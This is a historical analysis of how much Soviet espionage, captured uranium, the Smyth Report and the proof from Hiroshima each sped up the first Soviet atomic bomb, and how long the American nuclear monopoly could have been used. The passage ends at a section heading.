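The Soviets repeated the work even when they believed the stolen material. In a reply to a reader of his blog post *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) explains that they did not entirely trust the material and redid all the work independently. He considers it very difficult to say how much time the spies saved, although estimates of one to two years are common. An experiment goes faster when the person who orders it has a good idea of the answer. Doing the experiments also taught the Soviet engineers things they needed to know to make the parts themselves.

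The Soviets also had to build factories to make use of the documents. Wellerstein points out that most of the work of building a nuclear weapon lies in making the material for it. The Soviets had some stolen information on how to do this, but had to work out most of it themselves. The spies' most detailed information was about the design of the bomb's mechanism, but the design was not what held up the 1949 test.

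### Why American security failed

The Manhattan Project's security officers had some success. Their main goal was to keep the secret from Germany and Japan, and no German or Japanese spy penetrated the project. They also detected several Soviet attempts at espionage. In February 1943 they learned that Soviet agents were trying to reach physicists at the University of California, Berkeley. They put the physicists under surveillance and, where they could, had them drafted into the Army and posted away from sensitive work. Klehr and Haynes describe in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* how the FBI and Army intelligence identified Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, as a spy.

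The security staff at Los Alamos listened to telephone calls and read the mail but caught none of the spies, which Wellerstein calls one of the great ironies of the place. They were looking for suspicious behaviour, but the spies were ordinary staff doing their normal jobs.

The Soviet Union was also an ally, and the United States was already sending it vast amounts of goods and industrial information under Lend-Lease, the American wartime aid programme. Soviet officials called the stolen atomic papers "Super Lend-Lease" and flew them out from the same airfield as the ordinary shipments. A scientist who thought an ally deserved to know about the bomb could tell himself that he was only extending his government's existing policy.

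Most of the spies acted out of conviction. According to OSTI, they usually approached Soviet intelligence themselves and did not do it for money. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the "good of the world" worked better than payment, and some spies were disgusted when their contacts offered to pay them. Investigators therefore lacked some of the usual signs of espionage, such as unexplained income.

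OSTI concludes that the United States very probably could not have prevented Soviet penetration, given the size of the existing spy network and the number of Americans who sympathised with communism. This is persuasive for the project as a whole but less so for Fuchs, who had been an active communist as a student in Germany. The Americans relied on Britain to vet the members of its mission and made few checks of their own. A rule against anyone with a communist past would have excluded him. But many American physicists had belonged to the Communist Party before the war, so it would also have excluded other scientists the project needed.

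Los Alamos gave technicians and others outside the scientific staff only the information they needed for their own tasks, and Carr thinks this greatly restricted what Seborer could learn. But the laboratory let its scientists discuss problems across divisions, because they could not have solved them otherwise. Fuchs learned so much because he was good at his job and needed the information to do it.

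The Americans and British also missed a chance to catch Fuchs sooner. Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet code clerk, defected in Canada in 1945, and the investigation that followed turned up a notebook with Fuchs's name in it. Time's *Worse Than Murder* reports that nobody saw its significance for a long time, and four years passed before his arrest. Following up on the notebook would probably have been too late to protect the bomb design, which Moscow had by October 1945, but it could have stopped what Fuchs passed on after he returned to Britain in 1946.

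Investigators identified Fuchs in August 1949, the month of the Soviet test, and he confessed in January 1950. AFSA (1950), a memorandum by the Armed Forces Security Agency, the American military's codebreakers, lists him among the spies who appeared in decrypted messages from 1944. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates continued to discount the theft until at least July 1950.

Steury explains that the office's analysts thought the Soviet shortage of high-grade uranium ore cancelled out anything the Soviets might have gained from spies or German scientists. A shortage of ore could have kept a stolen bomb design from leading to an earlier test, but the most important information had helped Kurchatov decide how to use the uranium he had.

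## What was published, and what Hiroshima proved

Soviet scientists learned a good deal about Western atomic work without spies. They read Western physics journals until Western physicists stopped publishing on fission. In August 1945 the destruction of Hiroshima showed everyone that a bomb would work, and a few days later the American government released the Smyth Report. A disclosure shortens a lead only if the rival notices it, learns something new from it, and can use that knowledge on a step that is holding up its project.

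### Physics papers before the silence

Otto Hahn published the discovery of fission almost immediately, although the Nazi government worried him. The next question was whether each fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of such a reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because of its military uses. In early 1939, as Ord recounts, he persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish on the subject, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to do the same. On 22 April the team reported in *Nature* how many neutrons a fission releases, and the number was high enough for a chain reaction. A week later the New York Times ran an article on the possibility of large fission explosions, and German scientists and officials met in secret to discuss fission.

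If the Paris group had not published, it would probably have delayed Soviet physicists only a little. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another after hearing of fission, and good physicists in Leningrad were likely to think of it too.

A paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, helped Soviet physicists more directly. It explained how to calculate a critical mass, and Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. Holloway says in Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that Zeldovich and Khariton built on this paper and calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. The German invasion interrupted their work before they could publish. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper for a secret memorandum to the British government, which led to the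 MAUD report and its figure of 25 pounds, or about 11 kilograms. The British kept this figure secret, although the method for calculating it had already been published. Despite the earlier Soviet calculation, when Kurchatov read the MAUD report in late 1942, he found a bomb much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

In 1940 an American group under Edwin McMillan published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Scientists working on secret atomic research protested because they saw that it pointed towards a new bomb material. Soviet physicists overlooked the paper for three years and went to it for details only after spies had told Moscow about plutonium. British and German scientists also overlooked a 1940 Soviet paper that gave the correct value of graphite as a moderator, which both had measured wrongly. A paper is of little use to readers who don't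 yet know why it matters, so counting each one as a loss from the day it appears overestimates the damage. But the paper remains available, and a rival can return to it after getting a hint from elsewhere.

American scientists eventually stopped publishing important results. Szilard persuaded Fermi to hold back his work on graphite, and another physicist to hold back an article on the idea of a plutonium bomb. Georgy Flerov noticed the change. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) describes how he had sent a paper to an American journal, whose editors printed it because they feared that a refusal would reveal secret work. No response appeared in the American journals. Flerov wrote to a colleague in the government that this "stamp of silence" was the best sign of intense work abroad, and when he got no answer, he wrote to Stalin.

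Flerov was right, but he could not be certain, because physicists had also left their usual research to work on radar. He also could not tell from the silence which methods the Americans were using. Ord writes that the Soviets had noticed the missing names in 1940, in which case more than a year passed before Flerov's warning reached Stalin in April 1942. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided giving this clue, because they would have had to keep well-known physicists publishing on harmless topics during a crash programme.

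### What the Smyth Report disclosed

Groves commissioned the Smyth Report from Henry DeWolf Smyth, the chairman of Princeton's physics department. The government released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki and before Japan surrendered. The Army printed about 1,000 copies at first. Princeton University Press published an edition in September, and its 60,000 copies sold out on the day of publication, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*.

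Groves wanted the report published because he expected secrets to leak. About half a million people had worked on the project, and many of the scientists would soon return to universities. A published account would show them exactly what they could discuss, and the government could prosecute anyone who revealed more. Many scientists supported publication because they thought citizens of a democracy needed the facts. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) describes the result as important information for the public, combined with a threat of prison for anyone who revealed anything more.

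In a talk published by Carnegie Council (2010), Gordin explains that the report could include only what a well-equipped laboratory could work out within one to two years. A single fact that passed this test could still save a rival up to two years of work. The savings from several facts would not simply add up, since a country can study many problems at once. But some problems can't be started until others are solved, and the test didn't account for this because it was applied to each fact separately.

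Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* disclosed most of the project's outline. It covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production, but left out implosion and other key technical details. It reported that in May 1942 Conant had counted five ways of making bomb material that seemed about equally likely to succeed. Three separated uranium isotopes, and two made plutonium in reactors, using either graphite or heavy water. Taking all five to production was expected to cost $500 million, less than a third of what the Americans eventually spent.

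Even this outline would have been valuable to a country with no spies. Germany had rejected graphite after its faulty measurement and never found the mistake. A German physicist who read that the Americans had built graphite reactors would have known to measure again. Szilard complained that the report "clearly indicates the road" that other nations would have to travel. Groves thought they could learn the general outline from newspapers anyway, and he was probably right, because so many people had been involved.

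Leaving implosion out of the report gave only limited protection. After the war, a group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb held seminars on the physics behind the report and turned their notes into a book. According to a letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly, they submitted it in 1946, security concerns delayed it until 1948, and they agreed to drop their discussion of implosion. They may have heard of the idea from colleagues, but by 1946 people outside the project were already writing about one of its most sensitive secrets.

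### The missing sentence

The August edition of the report included a sentence revealing that an unforeseen poisoning effect had nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from operating. Poisoning occurs when fission products that absorb neutrons build up in a reactor, which can stop the chain reaction. Groves had considered the Hanford problem a borderline secret, and someone evidently had second thoughts about revealing it, because the Princeton edition left the sentence out.

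The Russian edition mainly followed the Princeton text but included the missing sentence word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who reviewed the translation in 1948, concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had examined the report in great detail. Ord believes that the difference between the two editions alerted the Soviets to the importance of poisoning. Shepherd Express' review of Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* quotes his more general observation that knowing a fact is forbidden is often as valuable as knowing the fact itself.

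The Russian edition proves that someone noticed the cut, but not that reactor designers changed anything because of it. If they did, the warning came at a useful time, because the Soviets had not yet designed their production reactor. The first edition was already public by then, so the Americans could not have recovered the secret, but they could at least have avoided drawing attention to the sentence by leaving it in.

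### How much the report helped the Soviet Union

Ord thinks the Smyth Report was relatively little use to the Soviets because their spies had already told them much of what it contained. In his view, it mainly confirmed espionage reports that were sometimes unreliable. The timing of the most important decision supports his view, since Kurchatov proposed the plutonium route more than two years before the report appeared.

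Gordin gives the Smyth Report much more credit, because only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could read the stolen papers. Everyone else needed to know how many plants the project required, what order the processes came in and what factory workers had to understand. The Soviets translated the report and distributed it widely. The novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn later wrote that he had read it over two nights in a labour camp and then lectured on it to his cellmates in a Moscow prison.

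The size of the workforce strengthens Gordin's case. By 1951, according to Holloway, more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project in some way. About 100,000 of them were in the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium works.

But Gordin underrates the stolen material when he says that none of the documents had a scale and that Fuchs and Hall passed on only the basic idea of implosion. Kramer notes in *Documenting the Early Soviet Nuclear Weapons Program* that the plan Beria received in October 1945 included the bomb's dimensions. Gordin's point about scale may still be true of the factories. A Jackson Free Press review of his book goes further and says he argues convincingly that none of the spies' information was crucial. Yet in his 2010 talk, Gordin called it "crucial" that the spies had told the Soviets a plutonium bomb needed implosion.

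Ord and Gordin can both be largely right, because Ord writes about what the project's leaders knew and Gordin about what its engineers and workers knew. Whether the Smyth Report brought the first test forward depends on how much a shortage of trained people was delaying the reactor and the chemical plant. Kurchatov's staff could have written their own manual, but they would have had to disguise any stolen information in it. With the report, a manager could explain the general plan to a new engineer without putting a spy at risk. Frank von Hippel notes that countries seeking a bomb found the report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves. Barton Bernstein, a contributor to the symposium by Schweber and colleagues, thinks it is still unclear how much the report sped up the Soviet bomb.

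### Proof that a bomb would work

Ord describes the knowledge that a bomb was feasible as a single bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. It mattered because a government could spend a fortune on a bomb and end up with nothing. He compares the decision to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets the prize. Before 1945 nobody outside the American project knew whether success would take years or decades, or how much money would be enough. In a simple form, a bomb project is worth starting if

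chance of success × value of the bomb > cost of the project

If a government thinks a bomb would be worth five times the cost of the project, it should go ahead only if the chance of success is better than one in five. Hiroshima raised that chance to near certainty for a large industrial country willing to keep spending, and it removed much of the doubt about the bomb's value. According to Smyth, Conant had asked in 1942 whether atomic bombs would be decisive or merely supplementary weapons. If they were decisive, there was virtually no limit to what the country should spend on them, but nobody then knew how effective they would be.

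Spies could not give Stalin the same assurance, partly because Beria suspected that their reports were a trick. In May 1945, after Germany's defeat, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. The spies reported that the coming American test was expected to yield the equivalent of only 5,000 tons of TNT, less than a quarter of what RDS-1 later produced. Holloway believes Hiroshima shocked Stalin even though he knew about the American project.

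Stalin signed the order for a full effort on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima. The order gave the Special Committee authority over research, uranium prospecting and building the bomb, including the use of uranium deposits in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. The committee had almost unlimited control over its funding, and a special department of the state planning agency had to find whatever resources the committee needed. The order also put Beria in charge of all atomic espionage and called for more of it. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. Carnegie Quarterly reports that he told Kurchatov to "ask for whatever you like" and promised he would not be refused.

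The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, a member of the Special Committee, objected to the cost. In November 1945 he wrote to Stalin that Beria's approach was "beyond our means and will take a long time", and asked to leave the project. But he did not doubt that the Soviet Union could build a bomb, and thought a better-planned programme could do so quickly and cheaply.

Stalin probably had other reasons for his order besides the proof that a bomb could work. Hiroshima also gave him a stronger motive, because he expected the United States to use its monopoly to shape the postwar settlement. Three Soviet officials who attended the Potsdam conference in July later recalled that Stalin spoke of speeding up the project after Truman hinted at a powerful new weapon. If they remembered correctly, he had begun to change his mind before Hiroshima. The end of the war also freed people and materials, although the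 modest request of May suggests that peace in Europe was not enough by itself. There is no good way to separate the effects of the proof and the threat, since Stalin learned of both from the same explosion.

The American government could have withheld the Smyth Report for years, but using the bomb in war was bound to reveal that a bomb was possible.

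## How much time each source saved

Stolen reports, captured uranium, the Smyth Report and the example of Hiroshima each helped the Soviet Union with a different part of the work. The Soviets could not carry out the 1949 test until they had enough plutonium, so the stolen bomb design may have saved less time than one would expect.

### Why the savings do not add up

Ord sets out the requirements for a bomb in a diagram. A country had to complete every step in some groups and only one step in others. Bomb material and a working design were both necessary, so help with one of them could not bring the test forward past the date when the other was ready. The Soviet designers finished before there was plutonium for a core, which gave them some slack. A theft that speeds up only the design then saves less than it seems to:

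time saved on the test = time saved on the design − slack

If the slack is longer than the time saved on the design, the theft saves nothing.

The table applies this to rounded, illustrative dates, with the design ready at the start of 1949 and the material ready in the middle of the year. Without the stolen plans, the design would have taken one or two years longer. Losing the German uranium would have delayed the material by one year, and learning of the plutonium route late would have delayed it by two.

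| Case | Material ready | Design ready | Bomb ready | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the help the Soviets had | Mid-1949 | Early 1949 | Mid-1949 | 0 |
| No stolen plans, one more year of design | Mid-1949 | Early 1950 | Early 1950 | 6 |
| No stolen plans, two more years of design | Mid-1949 | Early 1951 | Early 1951 | 18 |
| No German uranium | Mid-1950 | Early 1949 | Mid-1950 | 12 |
| No German uranium and no stolen plans, two more years of design | Mid-1950 | Early 1951 | Early 1951 | 18 |
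| Plutonium route found late | Mid-1951 | Early 1949 | Mid-1951 | 24 |
| Plutonium route found late and no stolen plans, two more years of design | Mid-1951 | Early 1951 | Mid-1951 | 24 |

If designing the bomb without the stolen plans had taken two more years, losing the plans would have delayed it by 18 months, and losing the German uranium by 12. Losing both would have delayed it by 18 months rather than 30, because the designers would have kept working while the project waited for material. If the Soviets had also learned of the plutonium route two years later, the stolen plans would have saved no time, because their own designers would have finished before there was enough plutonium for a core. Any estimate of how much time the spies saved therefore depends on what other help one assumes the Soviets had.

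### The usual estimate of one to two years

Most estimates of the time espionage saved are between one and two years. Fuchs himself gave that figure in January 1950, and other physicists agreed, according to *Nucleair evenwicht* (Botermans, 2024), a master's thesis at Leiden University. Georgy Flerov, whose letter had warned Stalin in 1942, said it saved one to two years at most, in an interview in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). He added that Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make the explosives, reactors and plutonium at home. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years.

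Holloway's view is less clear. Carnegie Quarterly, in its article on his book, reports his belief that stolen secrets saved "months or even years". It also says that, on the best estimates, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Those two years run from 16 to 40 months after the actual test, which is consistent with a saving of one to two years but also with one of more than three.

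The agreement on one to two years is weaker evidence than it looks. Fuchs knew the American project well but had never seen the Soviet one, and he was surprised that a country so damaged by war had built the necessary industry so quickly. Flerov had worked on the Soviet bomb and had reason to understate the spies' contribution. Later writers may also have repeated the figure without recalculating it.

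Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who joined the Soviet project in 1948, gave the spies far more credit. By Botermans's reading of his memoirs, he thought the bomb would have come much later, or perhaps not at all, without American information. But Sakharov worked mainly on the hydrogen bomb, and "not at all" is hard to believe, since the Soviets tested a better bomb of their own design in 1951. Edward Teller, who had good reason to take Soviet spying seriously, thought the Soviets could have built the weapons on their own once they knew a bomb was possible.

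### What the news of plutonium was worth

According to Ord, the historian Richard Rhodes puts the saving at two years, mainly because the Soviets learned of the plutonium route in March 1943 rather than August 1945. Rhodes presumably chose the later date because they would have learned of the route then from the Smyth Report. The dates are 29 months apart, so he counts most of that interval as time saved on the bomb.

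He can be right only if the Soviets used most of those months for work that would otherwise have delayed the test. They could not have run a reactor. In 1943 they had only a couple of tonnes of uranium, far too little for a graphite reactor. A heavy-water reactor needed only one or two tonnes, but they had very little heavy water and had only begun to build plants to make it. A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books describes both shortages.

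The early news let Kurchatov work on the reactor's design and its graphite during the war. Without it, he would have had to start both after the war, but he would still have had more than a year to work on them, because there was little uranium metal until the second half of 1946. He might have finished the design quickly and taken longer over the graphite, so a late start could have delayed him by a few months to more than a year.

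Soviet physicists might also have thought of plutonium without help, as German physicists had in July 1940 and British ones in early 1941. But they had overlooked the American paper on neptunium. The German invasion partly excuses this, because it stopped most of their nuclear research in June 1941. Rhodes's estimate of two years is possible but near the top of the plausible range.

### What the bomb design was worth

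Even with a detailed plan of a bomb that had worked, the engineers at KB-11 took 33 months, from April 1946 to January 1949, to solve the last design problems. Their own design, RDS-2, took about 41 months from the first experiments in the spring of 1948 to the test in September 1951. If the laboratory had started an original design in April 1946 and taken 41 months, it would have finished in September 1949, so by this estimate the plans saved only a few weeks.

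The true figure is probably higher. By 1948 the designers had two years' experience of implosion, much of it from copying the American bomb, so an original design started in 1946 would have taken them longer. They also had to fit their early work on RDS-2 around the copying, so the 41 months is a poor measure of how fast they could have worked at full effort. Nobody knows how far these two errors cancel out.

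News of implosion and of spontaneous fission in plutonium may have saved more time than the drawings. Holloway says in his interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Soviet scientists did not know about the spontaneous fission until Fuchs reported it, because they had no samples to test. They could not have made enough plutonium to discover it themselves before the F-1 reactor started in December 1946. Without the warning, KB-11 would probably have begun with a plutonium gun, as the Americans did. KB-11 opened in April 1946, so the warning could have spared it eight months or more of work on a bomb that would have fizzled.

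The implosion secrets could also have saved only a limited amount of time, because a uranium gun bomb did not need implosion. Holloway thinks the first Soviet bomb would have been of this type if the enrichment plants had worked sooner, but they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. They would then have needed time to make enough for a bomb. The Hiroshima bomb used 64 kilograms, though it would have worked with less. Even if Soviet scientists had failed completely at implosion, they would probably have had a uranium bomb in 1951 or 1952. This limit is approximate, because the enrichment plants had also benefited from stolen reports and might have started working later without them.

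### Britain's own bomb

Britain had much of the same knowledge because its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The British government decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, 69 months later. The Soviet crash programme took 48 months, with Fuchs as its best informant.

If a working design had been the main thing a country lacked, Britain should have built a bomb faster than the Soviet Union. The British case supports those, like Wellerstein, who think that making the material is most of the work. It does not show how much time the design saved, because Britain may have been slowed by a lack of money, people or urgency, and we cannot compare it with a Britain that stayed out of the American project.

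Britain's timeline also shows that proof of a working bomb does not make every government hurry. Stalin ordered a full effort two weeks after Hiroshima, but Britain took 17 months to decide to build a bomb. Britain's first test came 87 months after the Trinity test, and 18 of those months passed before that decision.

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make light atomic nuclei fuse, which can release far more energy than fission alone. The United States tested its first on 1 November 1952, in an explosion called Mike, with a yield equal to ten million tons of TNT. The Soviet Union tested two quite different devices over the next three years:

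- In August 1953 it exploded Sakharov's "layer cake", which alternated layers of fission and fusion fuel. The yield was 400,000 tons, and most of it came from fission.
- In November 1955 it exploded a two-stage bomb similar to the American design. The yield was 1.6 million tons, and this design could be made much larger.

The gap was nine months if the layer cake counts and about three years otherwise. Which figure to use depends on what the leader is worried about. The layer cake was about 18 times as powerful as RDS-1, more than enough to destroy a city, but its design could not be scaled up indefinitely.

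Since 1950, when Fuchs confessed to passing on early American work on the hydrogen bomb, people have argued about how much spies helped the Soviet hydrogen bomb program. In May 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe wrote to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that every important point of that early work had proved wrong. If the Soviets had relied on it, he argued, they must have failed in the same way. Teller replied that they could have reached a working design by modifying the early ideas. He also feared that Fuchs had told the Soviets about radiation implosion, the use of a fission bomb's radiation to compress the fusion fuel, which Los Alamos had discussed in 1946.

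Russian archives have since supported each man in part. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the Russian weapons scientist German Goncharov found in them that Fuchs had passed on radiation implosion, although Fuchs told the FBI that he had not. But Soviet scientists did not see why it mattered, and until early 1954 they kept trying to make the early American design work. Bethe was therefore right about where that design would lead, and Teller was right about the leak. Goncharov thinks that intelligence helped give the Soviets as many ideas in 1950 as the Americans had.

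In 1948 the Soviet leaders set up two groups to study the hydrogen bomb and gave Fuchs's information only to Yakov Zeldovich's. Sakharov belonged to the other, and Holloway knows of no evidence that intelligence played a part in the layer cake. The groups were not fully separate, because Kurchatov asked Sakharov's group to check Zeldovich's calculations. Even so, Zeldovich's group spent years on the stolen design, which failed, while Sakharov's produced the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. A stolen idea can delay a rival if the leader's own scientists have not yet discovered that it is wrong.

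An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that American tests, not Fuchs, gave other powers essential information for building the bomb. Soviet records support only a weak form of this claim. After Mike, Soviet officials were not sure that the explosion had been thermonuclear. Debris they collected from the Bravo test of March 1954 convinced them that the Americans had a true hydrogen bomb, but Holloway says they did not work out the design from it. In November 1955 Kurchatov, Khariton and two officials told the Soviet leadership that the Americans had probably found the same principle, judging by the size of the American explosions. If the Soviets had copied the principle, they would not have had to guess. They seem to have learned from the tests mainly that a very large bomb was possible, much as they had learned from Hiroshima that a fission bomb was possible.

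An early Soviet start explains the short gap of 1953 more simply than theft does. Truman announced the American hydrogen bomb programme on 31 January 1950, and Stalin signed the decrees for a Soviet one less than a month later, about 32 months before the Americans tested Mike. For the fission bomb, the full Soviet effort had begun only after the Americans had finished theirs. The layer cake took about three and a half years from the decrees, not much less than RDS-1 had taken, but most of that time had passed before Mike.

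A rival can therefore finish close behind the leader without a stolen design if it starts early enough. The comparison is weaker evidence of how long the first Soviet atomic bomb would have taken without spies, because by 1950 the Soviet Union had a production reactor, an experienced weapons laboratory and a tested fission bomb, all of which it lacked in 1945.

### A range for each source

The ranges below are rough judgements based on these estimates and dates. Each range is how much earlier the first Soviet test came because of that source, given the other help the Soviets had, so adding the rows would count some months twice.

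| Source | Time saved | How firm the range is |
|---|---|---|
| News of the plutonium route in 1943 | 6 months to 2 years | Fairly weak. Rhodes gives the upper figure, but the shortage of uranium suggests less |
| Stolen bomb design, including implosion | 0 to 18 months | Weak. Nobody knows how long an original design would have taken |
| All espionage together | 1 to 2 years, possibly 3 | Moderate. Many estimates agree, but most are personal judgements |
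| Captured German uranium | 6 to 12 months | The firmest. Kurchatov said a year, and the output of the mines makes this plausible |
| German specialists | Perhaps some months | Very weak. There is no good estimate for Riehl's work on uranium metal |
| Smyth Report | 0 to 6 months | Weak. It depends on how much a shortage of trained staff was delaying the plants |
| Proof from Hiroshima that a bomb works | Unknown, possibly more than any other source | It clearly affected Stalin's decision, but there is no basis for a number |

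The estimated range of time saved by the Smyth Report is short because spies had already told the Soviet project's leaders most of what it contained. Without the spies, the report would have saved the Soviets much more time, since it would have given them the plutonium route in August 1945. Because publication and spying could each supply some of the same information, Rhodes's estimate goes no higher than about two years, and stopping every spy would have gained the United States less time than the value of the stolen papers suggests.

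Soviet research has no row because its contribution cannot be subtracted in the same way. The other sources would have saved no time without physicists who could check the stolen documents and engineers who could build the plants. Holloway makes this point about the physicists, who could use the intelligence well because their work before the war had been advanced.

If espionage saved one to two years, the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years without it, until some time between August 1950 and August 1951. That is at the end of the two-to-five-year range given by the scientists who made forecasts in 1945, or just past it. Groves's forecast of 15 to 20 years would still have been at least nine years too long. The CIA's most probable date of mid-1953 would have been about two to three years late. It is also later than the end of 1952, the latest date in Carnegie Quarterly's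 account for a Soviet bomb built without spies.

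## What the United States could have done with its lead

For most of the four years of its monopoly, the United States had few bombs and few aircraft that could carry them. The time that mattered for strategy was the usable window, which opens when the leader has built up enough force for its purpose and closes when the rival can retaliate:

usable window = date the rival can retaliate − date the leader's build-up ends

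A country may still be able to use its lead after its rival's first nuclear test, because one experimental bomb does not give the rival a force that can strike back. It may also lose that chance much earlier if the rival can do unacceptable damage with conventional weapons.

### Bombs and aircraft

Truman's government kept the size of the stockpile so secret that few civilian officials or military officers knew it. The bomb totals and explosive power below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

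| Year | Bombs | Increase on the year before | Total explosive power, in thousands of tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 37 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 120 | 4,190 |
| 1950 | 299 | 129 | 9,530 |

The stockpile grew by only 11 bombs between 1945 and 1947, then by 286 over the next three years. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission probably had parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. In 1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one, and in the middle of that year all the assembly teams combined could prepare only two a day.

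Until mid-1948 the B-29, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, was the only aircraft that could drop an atomic bomb. About 30 to 35 of them had been modified to do so, all in one bomb group in New Mexico. They could not reach the Soviet Union from there and would have needed bases abroad. The longer-range B-36 began to enter service in June 1948, and two years later the United States had more than 260 aircraft that could deliver atomic bombs to Soviet targets.

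The crews were not ready either. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force, in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target. In 303 bombing runs, crews typically missed by 10,100 feet, too far for a bomb like Hiroshima's to destroy the target.

Some of this delay was a choice. Truman hoped for a time that the United Nations would take control of atomic energy, and he kept the bombs in civilian hands. By September 1945, planners in the Army Air Forces had worked out how many bombs they wanted, but Groves thought the number was too high because he expected each bomb to destroy a larger area than they had assumed. It was September 1948, during the Berlin blockade, before Truman approved a policy paper requiring the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons in a war.

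### What an atomic attack would have achieved

The armed forces had a plan for atomic war before they had a careful estimate of what it would accomplish. The Secretary of Defense asked for one in October 1948, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, gave the job to six officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. In May 1949, three months before the Soviet test, Harmon, Rice and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assessed the opening phase of a plan called TROJAN. Strategic Air Command would attack 70 Soviet urban areas in about 30 days, mainly with atomic bombs. They reached these conclusions:

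- Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 per cent, though the loss would not be permanent. The oil refineries would suffer severely, and aviation fuel would soon run short.
- As many as 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be casualties, in cities with a combined population of 28 million.
- The attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' control. It would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight, because it would seem to confirm what their government had told them about foreign powers.
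- Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Shortages of fuel and equipment would slow them down later.

The physical damage in this list is close to a best case for the Americans. The committee had to assume that every planned bomb reached its target area, because another group was studying how many bombers would get through. It also assumed a typical miss of 3,000 feet, less than a third of the typical miss by LeMay's crews.

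The conclusion about surrender is harder to check. The Joint Chiefs accepted it as probably the best estimate so far but called it informed opinion on a controversial matter. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany, roughly ten times the committee's figure, and had fought on. But those deaths came over four years, and nobody could know how a government would react to losing much of 70 cities in a month. Japan had surrendered soon after two atomic bombs, but it was already close to defeat.

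Harmon and colleagues called the bomb the only means of rapidly inflicting serious damage on vital parts of the Soviet war economy. They wanted to use it early if war came, but expected that other forces would have to finish the war.

The Joint Chiefs built this assumption into their next emergency war plan, OFFTACKLE, which they approved in December 1949 and kept for two years. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, Holloway describes a plan that largely repeated the Second World War. The Soviet army would push the Western allies out of continental Europe. The allies would hold Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union from a distance, and later fight their way back. Judging from the fragmentary Soviet evidence, planners in Moscow expected much the same war.

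The planners expected to retreat because the Soviets had the advantage on land. By a British count in March 1949, the Western powers could gather about ten divisions against a Soviet attack. The Soviets had 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe and at least 135 more at home. In November 1948 Truman approved a policy paper with an estimate that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. Some American estimates of Soviet strength were too high, but even a much weaker Soviet army could probably have beaten ten divisions.

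### When the Soviet Union could strike back

The test of August 1949 used up the plutonium the Soviets had. According to Holloway, they did not have enough for a second bomb until 1 November, or for a third until 28 December. Burr writes that they had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

The better sources don't support the figure of 300 to 400 Soviet warheads by 1953 that people sometimes use when comparing the bomb with AI. The CIA's draft estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Attack on the US through Mid-1955* (March 1953) forecast 300 Soviet bombs by the middle of 1955, with a possible range of 200 to 600. The CIA had been badly wrong about the first Soviet test, so its forecast calls for some caution. But it had seen three Soviet tests by then, and a country that began producing bombs in quantity only in 1953 is unlikely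 to have had 300 that year. The United States had 1,169 in 1953.

The Soviets also needed aircraft. Their only bomber known to be able to carry an atomic bomb a long way was the TU-4, a copy of the B-29. The CIA estimated that they had 900 to 950 ready for use at the start of 1953. A standard TU-4 with a 10,000-pound load could fly about 1,700 nautical miles and return, far enough to reach Britain but not the United States. On a one-way flight from the far north-east of Siberia, it could reach the western United States. If the Soviets removed most of its guns and refuelled it in the air, it could reach any American city, but in most cases the crew could not return.

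The analysts found no sign that Soviet crews had trained much in long-distance navigation or could refuel in the air. They also knew of no first-class airfields in that part of Siberia. A government desperate enough could still have sent bombers on one-way flights. Better aircraft came soon afterwards. By 1954, according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*, the Soviet Union had aircraft that could deliver its bombs to America, although the article gives the wrong year for the first Soviet test.

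### How long the window was

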